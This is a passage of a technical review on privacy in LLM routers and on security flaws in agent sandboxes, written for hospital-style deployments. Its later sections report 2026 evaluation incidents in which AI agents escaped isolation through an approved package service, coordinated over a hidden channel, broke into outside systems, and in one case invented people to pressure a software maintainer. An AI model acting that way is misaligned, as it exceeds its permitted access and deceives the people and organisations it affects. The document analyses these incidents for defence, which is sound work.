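The results also depend heavily on the kinds of data in the test. On 1,000 texts that people had labelled for personal information, PAAC's leakage was 1.1% for phone numbers, 14.6% for names and 23.4% for credentials. On the family puzzles, PAAC leaked no names, while a standard tool based on fixed patterns leaked 39.4%. But on general-knowledge questions, where the task was to hide the things each question was about, PAAC's leakage was 42.0% and the standard tool's was 6.3%.

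In PAAC's tests on agents, three models listed the sensitive items using the same categories PAAC was told to hide, so anything outside those categories counted as harmless. The categories for customer service included order numbers and product names but no health information, so a diagnosis in a customer-service conversation wouldn't have affected the score. A hospital would have to write its own categories and have clinical staff mark up a sample of its notes, including ones with abbreviations and incomplete sentences.

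That sample should also record how much harmless text a detector hides. GPT-5 wrote one set of detection rules that missed few names because they matched almost any run of capitalised words, but 80% of what they hid as names were not names. In a medical note, rules like that could remove the names of drugs and diseases.

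## What routers in use send out, and what their logs reveal

PRISM and PAPILLON are designed to limit what leaves the user's machine, while most routers in use are designed to get good answers for less money.

### Routers that choose by cost and quality

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, describe an open-source router that chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They trained it mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For each request *q*, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. It then applies a threshold *α*:

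- if P(strong model wins | *q*) ≥ *α*, use the strong model
- otherwise, use the weak model

A higher *α* saves more money. In tests in 2024, RouteLLM cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. The rule does not include sensitivity. If *α* is 0.6 and the router's estimate for a question about a patient's apixaban dose is 0.7, the question goes to the strong model, whether that model is local or external.

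*RouteJudge* (2026) still describes routing as a trade-off between quality, cost, speed and the needs of the task. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, rates each request and weighs the rating against prices, cache status and benchmark results. Customers can limit the choice in advance, for example to models with zero data retention. The router then picks the best value within those limits, so a customer who wants patient data to stay local has to set that rule separately.

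In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found that routers often react to a request's subject instead of its difficulty. One version of RouteLLM sent almost every simple coding, maths and translation request to GPT-4o, although a small model could have answered as well. When they added maths or coding words to requests on other subjects, an average of 98% switched to the strong model. If the strong model is external, a web page containing such words might therefore cause a router to send out a patient's record, even without a hidden instruction.

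They also ran a privacy test with 200 requests from PAPILLON's dataset, all containing personal details. The router could choose GPT-4o or Mistral-7B, a small open model. They called the result balanced and reported no privacy concern. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, read from their chart that 146 of the 200 requests went to GPT-4o, including 33 of the 50 about healthcare. If a hospital ran Mistral-7B itself and reached GPT-4o over the internet, the router would have sent two-thirds of the healthcare requests outside the hospital, so balance is the wrong standard there.

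The stronger model can be the local one, however. If a hospital ran Qwen3-235B on its own server alongside a cheap external model, the same kind of router would keep the difficult cases local and send the easy ones out. In Kassem and colleagues' tests of Amazon's routers, both models were external.

### What a log keeps without the text

A router's choice of model can also reveal something to people who never read the request. Chen surveyed the documentation and code of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record which caller used which model for each request, without storing the request's text: OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

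According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, AWS by default logs who made each ordinary model call, when, from which internet address and to which model. An optional log of AWS's content filters can also name the type of sensitive data they detected, such as an email address. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, an administrator can turn off the storage of prompts, but the log still keeps the model, cost and number of tokens, according to LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings*.

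Other products record the reason for the choice. According to *VSR Decision Tracking Headers*, vLLM Semantic Router labels each successful response with the subject it detected, such as "biology". Lo writes in *AutoRouter* that LiteLLM also sends its record of a routing decision to any connected logging tools. If a hospital used an outside company for monitoring, a request could stay on the local model while a record of that choice went to the company.

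Administrators, security staff and finance departments may have access to such records. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone's requests. The records may also outlast the text of the requests, because LiteLLM keeps its spending log indefinitely unless someone sets a retention limit. Chen is mainly concerned that an employer could use the log to work out which employees often ask about health or self-harm.

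### Patterns in 1.7 million real requests

Chen tested this with about 1.7 million requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Two routers, RouteLLM and an older open model called notdiamond-0001, sent each request to either a strong or a weak model. Chen set each router's threshold so that half of the non-sensitive requests went to the strong model.

Sensitive requests may be longer or shorter than others, and logs often record length anyway, so Chen compared requests at matched length. Suppose a router sends 40% of short comparison requests and 60% of long ones to the strong model. If 80% of medical requests are short, the fair comparison is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, not the simple average of 50%. The table gives the difference from the matched rate in percentage points. A negative number means the strong model received a smaller share of the sensitive requests than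 of comparison requests at matched length.

| Subject of request | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 | Status of the RouteLLM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −28 | Pre-registered, main test |
| Self-harm | −24 | −10 | Pre-registered, main test |
| Sexual content | +10 | −5 | Pre-registered, secondary |
| Violence | +7 | −5 | Pre-registered, secondary |
| Medical | −33 | −15 | Pre-registered, but exploratory because the labels failed a check |

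In a *pre-registered* test, the researcher fixes the method and success criteria before seeing the results. An *exploratory* result only suggests something to test further. Chen stored the plans in a private repository, so outsiders have only Chen's own record of when they were fixed.

The medical results are exploratory because a language model decided which requests were medical. Chen required 85% of the requests the model marked as medical to actually be medical, but in a check only 70% were. The check was weak because another AI model supplied the reference answers.

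Repeated prompts also inflated some results. Of the harassment requests in the main test, 61% repeated a prompt from the data Chen had explored earlier. On new prompts, RouteLLM's gap shrank to 19 points for both harassment and self-harm. The medical gap hardly changed when Chen counted each distinct prompt once. In that count, the strong model received medical requests 31 points less often than comparable requests. Chen chose both analyses after seeing earlier results.

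A router can give good answers without treating subjects this differently. On a benchmark with known correct answers, the two routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the strong model 13 to 42 percentage points less often than other questions. An ideal router with the same budget, given advance information about where the strong model would help, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

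### What twenty choices reveal about a person

One choice is weak evidence about a request, but a log can contain many choices by the same person. Chen tested whether someone with access to the log could distinguish users whose requests were at least 20% medical from users with no medical requests.

The measure is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen frequent medical asker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen user from the other group, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a single choice between two models,

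AUC = ½ + ½ |*p* − *r*|,

where *p* and *r* are the rates at which the two groups' requests go to the strong model. RouteLLM sent 19% of medical requests and 50% of comparison requests there, which gives an AUC of about 0.65 for identifying a medical request from one choice.

The number of strong-model calls among a user's first 20 requests identified frequent medical askers with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for request length alone. This was Chen's main pre-registered user-level test, and the AUC of 0.71 fell short of the 0.75 target. The result is also exploratory because the test uses the same medical labels. With notdiamond-0001, the AUC was 0.66.

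An AUC of 0.71 is too low to identify an individual reliably. Fewer than 6% of the users in this test were frequent medical askers, so a list of the highest-scoring users would probably consist mostly of other people. The list could still harm someone if an employer acted on it. Hiding the detailed log would help little, because a bill that shows only the number of strong-model calls gives the same AUC.

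Chen also tested a router that sorts requests by subject. With a record of whether the router labelled each request "health", the AUC after 20 requests was 0.92. This figure is probably too high, because the same labels helped select the messages that the language model checked for medical content.

### When the choice of model is the label

The log of a router that keeps regulated data local reveals more than the log of one that sorts requests by subject, and it reveals more the more accurately the router separates that data. If the router sends every request with patient data to the local model and every other request to an external one, "local" in the log means "contains patient data". In the formula, *p* is 0 and *r* is 1 for the external model, so a single logged choice gives an AUC of 1.

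A detector's mistakes make the log a slightly less reliable sign of which calls contained patient data. The hospital's 98% detector kept 1,244 calls local each day, and 784 of them contained patient data, so a log entry marked "local" would correctly indicate patient data 63% of the time. Session labels based on the data source produce fewer false alarms, so their log entries would reveal more.

How much a routing log reveals depends on what its reader already knows. The reader would already expect a doctor who uses the discharge agent to work with patient records, but logs from the general writing assistant can reveal something new. If a nurse asks it about her own depression and a detector keeps the request local, the log shows that she typed something sensitive at a particular time. The external provider may also learn something if it can link the calls in a session and they stop when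 the session becomes restricted.

### Defences for a cost router

Chen used the medical requests to test several ways to make RouteLLM's choices less revealing. The last column gives the share of the router's expected benefit that remains, as estimated by the router.

| Defence | Gap per request, in points | AUC from the count of 20 choices | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33 | 0.72 | 100% |
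| Replace half of the choices with coin flips | −16 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Equal rates for each subject, perfect labels | 0 | 0.60 | 99% |
| Equal rates for each subject, cheap classifier | −15 | 0.65 | 99% |
| Keep one model for each conversation | −32 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Keep one model for each user | −20 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Send exactly half of each user's requests to each model | −5 | 0.50 | 23% |

The first AUC is 0.72 instead of 0.71 because Chen divided the users differently for this test.

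Under *equal rates*, the router sends the same share of each subject to the strong model among requests of similar length, choosing the requests most likely to benefit. On the benchmark with known answers, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and lowered costs by 2–4%, but it needs accurate subject labels. Chen's main pre-registered defence, which combined the cheap classifier with a loose limit on each user's share of strong-model calls, failed all four of its criteria.

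The "benefit kept" figures also need caution. On the benchmark, RouteLLM without any defence was 1.3 points less accurate than random choices with the same budget, so its own estimate of its value was unreliable.

The last defence seems perfect only against someone who sees just the totals. It sends the first request of each pair to the model the router chose and the second to the other model. If the router would have chosen strong, strong, weak, strong, the log shows strong, weak, weak, strong. Every pair contains one of each, so the totals don't depend on the router's choices, but the first entry in each pair is still the router's choice. Using only those entries, Chen got an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests. Chen added this attack after the original study, so it too is exploratory.

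None of these defences suits a rule that keeps regulated data local. With equal rates, the hospital would have to either send out some patient data or keep everything local.

### Adding noise to the record

*AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes using randomised response, the technique PRISM applies to words, to record whether a request stayed local. The record has two possible values, and the system stores the true one with probability e^*ε* / (e^*ε* + 1) and the false one otherwise.

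With *ε* = 1, 73% of entries are true and 27% are false. Of the hospital's 10,000 daily calls, 800 contain patient data. If the router correctly kept only those local, the log would list about 585 of them as "local", along with about 2,474 of the 9,200 harmless calls. Only 19% of the entries marked "local" would be true.

Gaikwad proves that an observer's advantage from one entry, meaning the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, cannot exceed tanh(*ε*/2). With *ε* = 1 the limit is 0.46, as with 73% correct detections and 27% false alarms. Gaikwad also proves that a fixed rule can't offer this kind of protection. If changing one name in a request always changes its route, an observer who sees the route can tell the two versions apart with certainty.

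Repeated calls weaken the protection, as they do with PRISM's random substitutes. In a restricted session of 20 calls, an average of 14.6 entries would read "local", compared with 5.4 in a harmless session. Drawing one random value for the whole session would avoid this. Gaikwad evaluated AVEC only in simulation, so it hasn't been tested with real models either.

Adding noise to the log also makes it less useful. A hospital may need to show exactly which records went to which company, which it can't do if a quarter of the entries are false. It could keep an accurate log for a few auditors and give everyone else the noisy one. But the external provider would still know which calls it received, and an accurate bill would reveal how many calls went out.

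### Why a local rule is harder to randomise

To hide the choice from the provider, the hospital would have to randomise the route itself. A random mistake by a cost router means a higher bill or a slightly worse answer, but a random mistake by the hospital's router could be an unlawful disclosure. With *ε* = 1, randomised response would send about 215 of the 800 daily calls with patient data to the external model, compared with the 16 that the 98% detector let through.

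The hospital can therefore add noise in only one direction, by keeping some harmless calls local. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics for a similar problem in publishing databases. If an organisation releases every harmless record and withholds every sensitive one, a missing record must be sensitive. The paper's solution never releases a sensitive record, and releases each harmless one with probability 1 − e^(−*ε*).

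Applied to routing, this gives the following daily figures for the hospital:

| *ε* | Harmless calls that may go out | Calls the local model must handle |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 800 |
| 1 | 63% | about 4,180 |
| 0.5 | 39% | about 6,380 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | about 9,120 |

With *ε* = 1, the local model does five times as much work, and 19% of the calls it handles contain patient data, the same share as in AVEC's noisy log. However, no patient data leaves the hospital. With *ε* = 0.1, the hospital hardly uses the external model.

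This protection also assumes that the observer cannot link one call to the next. All the calls in a restricted session stay local, so the hospital would have to randomize once per session. Even then, evidence about a person builds up across sessions. With *ε* = 1, ten local sessions in a row are about 22,000 times as likely if all ten contain patient data as if none do.

A fixed local route for the discharge agent avoids the problem. Every call has the same log entry, so the choice of model reveals only that someone used the agent.

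## Reported failures where components meet

A fixed local route keeps a patient's record inside the hospital only if the router, the runtime and the model server all work as designed. In 2026, software makers and security researchers reported flaws in several such components, and three organisations disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real outside systems. Most of these failures happened when one component acted on something it had received from another.

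### Policy and runtime

On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin on OpenShell and NemoClaw. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) counts 18 vulnerabilities in the bulletin, six of them in OpenShell. NVIDIA released updates at the same time, and the Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encourages users to install them.

Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for severity. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), one could let an attacker escape the sandbox and run code outside it. The other, described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), was an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in the interface that creates sandboxes and could have similar consequences. Both affected versions up to 0.0.33.

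A CVSS score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but not how often anyone exploits it. Both ratings assume an attacker with only limited access, which an agent following an injected instruction might already have. The score also rises when the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, so a flaw otherwise rated the same whose damage stayed inside OpenShell would score 8.8.

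Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults directly addresses the second flaw, because it would require the interface to accept only inputs on an allowlist.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes another OpenShell flaw, scored 8.5, that let an attacker bypass the rules on web paths and so read or alter data. In a flaw of this kind, the path that the policy check evaluates differs from the path that the network request reaches. The hospital's rule for one discharge letter is little more than the path `/patients/48213`, so this flaw might let the agent receive another patient's record even if the policy file were correct and the engine evaluated it correctly. NVIDIA's policy prover wouldn't catch the problem because it checks only the policy.

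An enforcement point can avoid such disagreements by converting each request to one standard form, checking that version, and forwarding it unchanged. It should refuse anything it can't convert. A second check at the destination also helps, and NVIDIA recommends checking high-impact actions in the system that performs them. For example, the hospital's record system could issue a credential that works only for patient 48213. If the supervisor then misread a path, the database would still refuse a request for another patient's record.

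The bulletin also covered a flaw in the opposite direction, from the controlling software to the software it controls. NVD's *CVE-2026-65091*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a malicious gateway could cause OpenShell to run operating-system commands. It makes sense for other components to follow the gateway's instructions, since it distributes their policies, but they should accept only the few kinds of instruction they need. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the gateway gains control of every machine that takes instructions from it.

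### Before the boundary exists

Some flaws take effect while an installer or setup program is building the sandbox. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) lists a flaw in NemoClaw's installation process that could run untrusted code. NVIDIA included this flaw in the August bulletin. The UAE Cyber Security Council had earlier warned of another NemoClaw flaw, which left secrets from the host machine readable inside new sandboxes. An injected instruction could then make the agent send those secrets out. NVIDIA fixed this second flaw in an early release.

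The second case undermines one of the main benefits of separation, which is keeping credentials outside the agent's environment. OpenShell and Azure SRE Agent both do this, but it doesn't protect other credentials that the setup process copies in. A network rule wouldn't reliably contain the leak either, because the agent must be allowed to reach some destinations. The hospital could search each new sandbox for secrets before starting the agent. It could also plant a harmless fake password on the host to check that the search would find a real one.

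### Runtime and local model

A flaw in NemoClaw let researchers reach a local model server and make lasting changes to the model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NVIDIA has patched the flaw.

Running a model locally helps keep data confidential but doesn't guarantee that the model is the one the hospital approved. Suppose an attacker altered the hospital's model so that it left kidney problems out of discharge letters. Every call would still take the right route, and the log would accurately record that it stayed local. The policy engine would allow each action because the agent is permitted to read the record and return a draft. Only the doctor who signs the letter could notice the omission.

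Such a change is also worse than a prompt injection in that it affects every session on every ward until someone replaces the model, whereas an injected instruction normally lasts for one session unless the agent saves it to memory.

The hospital should therefore protect the model server as a separate system. The server should accept requests only from the router, and permission to query the model shouldn't include permission to change it. Each time the server starts, staff could also compare the fingerprints of the model's files and settings with the approved ones, much as a router checks an attested external model.

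The August bulletin also included a less severe flaw at the same boundary. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65085* (2026) describes incorrect handling of output in OpenShell's inference proxy, which relays calls to the model. The flaw could disclose or alter a limited amount of data and has a severity score of 5.2.

### Runtime and network

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. AIR, a security start-up, found that an agent could send data to an unapproved server through an approved one. In mid-October, Vercel had no patch, and AIR had no evidence of attacks using the flaw but couldn't rule them out.

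The sandbox complied with its list of permitted destinations, since it never connected to the unapproved server itself. Such a list controls only the first connection. The hospital's drug-reference rule has the same limit. If an injected instruction put patient details in a request to the permitted website, a flaw in the website's server might pass them on, even if its operator is honest. The hospital cannot inspect that server.

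A local copy of the drug guidance would remove the connection altogether. Alternatively, the hospital could run a small relay that accepts only a drug's name from a fixed list and writes the web request itself. With 1,000 drugs on the list, each request could carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Sending an entire record would take thousands of requests, but a five-digit patient number would take only two, so the relay would also need to limit the number of requests per session.

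### Agent output and the host

In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, Fadilpašić (2026) raises the problem of programs outside the sandbox that read files a coding agent has written. If such a program acts on those files, it does so with its own permissions, which may be much wider than the agent's.

The program that receives a coding agent's files has to treat them as untrusted, for example by opening them in a second sandbox or ignoring any file that would change its own settings. A tighter sandbox around the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the developer needs the files outside it. Controls on the agent's action paths wouldn't cover what the receiving program does with the files.

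The discharge agent produces a letter, which is easier to handle. If the record system accepts only plain text, it will show the doctor any hidden command in the draft as text rather than run it.

### Three tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. They had separated the agents from the internet in different ways.

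| | Intended internet access | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, apart from an internal service for software packages | The separation was insufficient |
| Anthropic | None | Someone had misconfigured the separation |
| AISI | Open | Nothing separated the agents from the internet |

#### An approved service as the way out

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that could fetch files from outside. In July, agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They were looking for solutions to their test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. They used credentials that users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in Hugging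 Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the company's production *workers*, programs that process datasets.

The agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so the system had a way out even though each container could have passed a test for direct connections. The service had in effect become part of the reference monitor. Anderson's third requirement is that a reference monitor can be analysed completely, but nobody could do that for this service, which was a large commercial product.

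The service also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents shared one credential and left each other messages on the service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 would get out. If they can share what they find, one success may be enough for all 1,200 to get out.

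OpenAI removed the package service from these research environments and required agents to run in microVMs. It is also adding two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines, so a flaw in one shouldn't open the other.

Behavioural controls might also have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI designed these experiments knowing what had gone wrong, so the results probably make the controls look more effective than they are. They are still a reason to keep safety instructions in the prompt when a runtime enforces the limits,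 because a model that tries to break out less often is less likely to find a flaw.

Task difficulty also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that can't finish its work by permitted means has more reason to look for forbidden ones. A hospital that tightens a policy until the agent can't complete some letters should therefore give it a way to stop and report the problem.

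#### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

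Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The evidence largely supports this view, although the models behaved differently. The oldest of the three continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

The false statement in the prompt probably did more harm than no statement, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A hospital could make the same mistake by telling an agent that its patient records are all invented when someone has connected it to the live database. Prompts should describe a restriction only after staff have tested it, as *guardscope* tests a control before each run. A single attempt to reach an outside website would have revealed Anthropic's open connection before any model used it.

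#### Internet access without limits

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

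The agents didn't escape their sandbox, which kept them away from AISI's other systems as intended. But they only needed to read from certain websites to download tools, and they could also post messages and create accounts on any website. AISI used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of evaluation. An OpenShell policy could have allowed only GET requests to a few sites. This would have blocked most ways of posting a message, although a GET request can still carry data out.

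AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. No one had been watching the runs themselves, so by then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

### Could OpenShell have prevented the breach?

When NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, company executive Justin Boitano told reporters that it could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI developers had used it in early evaluations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) attributes to NVIDIA the stronger claim that its tools would have stopped the hack. NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion after the breach, so it has an interest in both the platform and the company that was breached.

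The claim is partly plausible. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. A monitor on separate hardware would have been harder for them to tamper with and could have cut them off from their model without waiting for a person to decide.

However, the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had approved, and an OpenShell policy for the same work would also have needed an entry for a package service. Narrower rules might have blocked the requests the agents used, but OpenAI had already added similar restrictions on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier compromise of the service. It blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the types of request agents could make, but agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

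OpenShell might have had its own weaknesses at the time of the breach. NVIDIA announced fixes for the sandbox escape and the path bypass about six weeks later. Agents that could find unknown flaws in one widely used product might have found these too.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reconstruction of the incident with its platform in place. Experiments on other external checks are a poor substitute because most used fixed lists of attacks, and none gave hundreds of capable agents several days to look for flaws in the enforcement software. The evidence is therefore consistent with "could have" but doesn't support "would have". A fair test would rebuild OpenAI's environment, include a flaw in the package service that NVIDIA's engineers didn't know about, and compare runs with and without the platform.

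### Causes that recur

OpenAI reported a flaw that closely resembles the OpenShell path flaw. The package service interpreted the same request one way when it chose where to store a file and another way when it fetched the file. An agent used the difference to store its own software under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran that software.

Tests of each part alone can easily miss this kind of fault, because either interpretation may be reasonable by itself. The hospital could instead compare logs from both sides of a boundary, which can expose a mismatch whatever its cause. For example, the supervisor's log might show that it approved a request for patient 48213, while the database's log shows that it returned patient 48214.

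The second cause is *trust in another component's output*. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems was a security company's scanner that checks packages for malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from that source as safe to install, and the model obtained the company's credentials as a result. The OpenShell component that obeys a malicious gateway and the host program that acts on an agent's files have the same flaw. In each case, the receiving program should limit what the input can do, even when it comes from a familiar source.

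Unclear ownership is harder to fix with software. OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages in the package service and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later.

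The incident response leaders didn't yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause or end a test. In Anthropic's case, neither company had checked that the connection was closed.

A hospital divides responsibility in similar ways. One team may run the record system, another the network and a third the model server, while a supplier maintains the runtime. Each connection between these systems needs a named owner who tests it after every update, and someone on duty at night needs the authority to stop the agent.

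### What case reports cannot show

The number of public reports about a product depends on how much people use it and how often its failures become public, as well as on its safety. If people run *n* sessions, a share *p* of them fail, and the public learns of a share *d* of the failures, the expected number of reports is *npd*. If 30% of failures became public, a product with a million sessions and one failure in 100,000 would produce three reports. A product with 100,000 sessions and one failure in 10,000 would also produce three, although it is ten times as likely to fail in any given session.

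The totals reported for the summer's incidents don't give a usable failure rate either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, and Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, but they searched for different things in different tests. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. And tests that instruct a model to break into a computer don't show how often an agent would misbehave while writing a discharge letter.

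Other cases have probably gone unnoticed. Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it reached hadn't detected anything. Outsiders depend mostly on the organisations' own accounts of the cases that became public. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI's premises. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

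Vulnerability counts are also biased toward software that people examine and report on. NVIDIA's bulletin lists 18 vulnerabilities because NVIDIA and outside researchers looked for flaws and NVIDIA published them. If the hospital had built its agent as a single program, nobody would issue a bulletin about it, and no vulnerability database would record that the program had no boundary between the model's code and the database password.

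Failures that a control prevents are the least visible. When a supervisor refuses a request for the wrong patient, the only trace is usually a line in a private log. NVIDIA supports a proposed exchange where organisations would share near misses as well as incidents. To estimate how often a control works, the organisations would also have to share how many sessions they ran and how many harmful actions they later found the control had missed.
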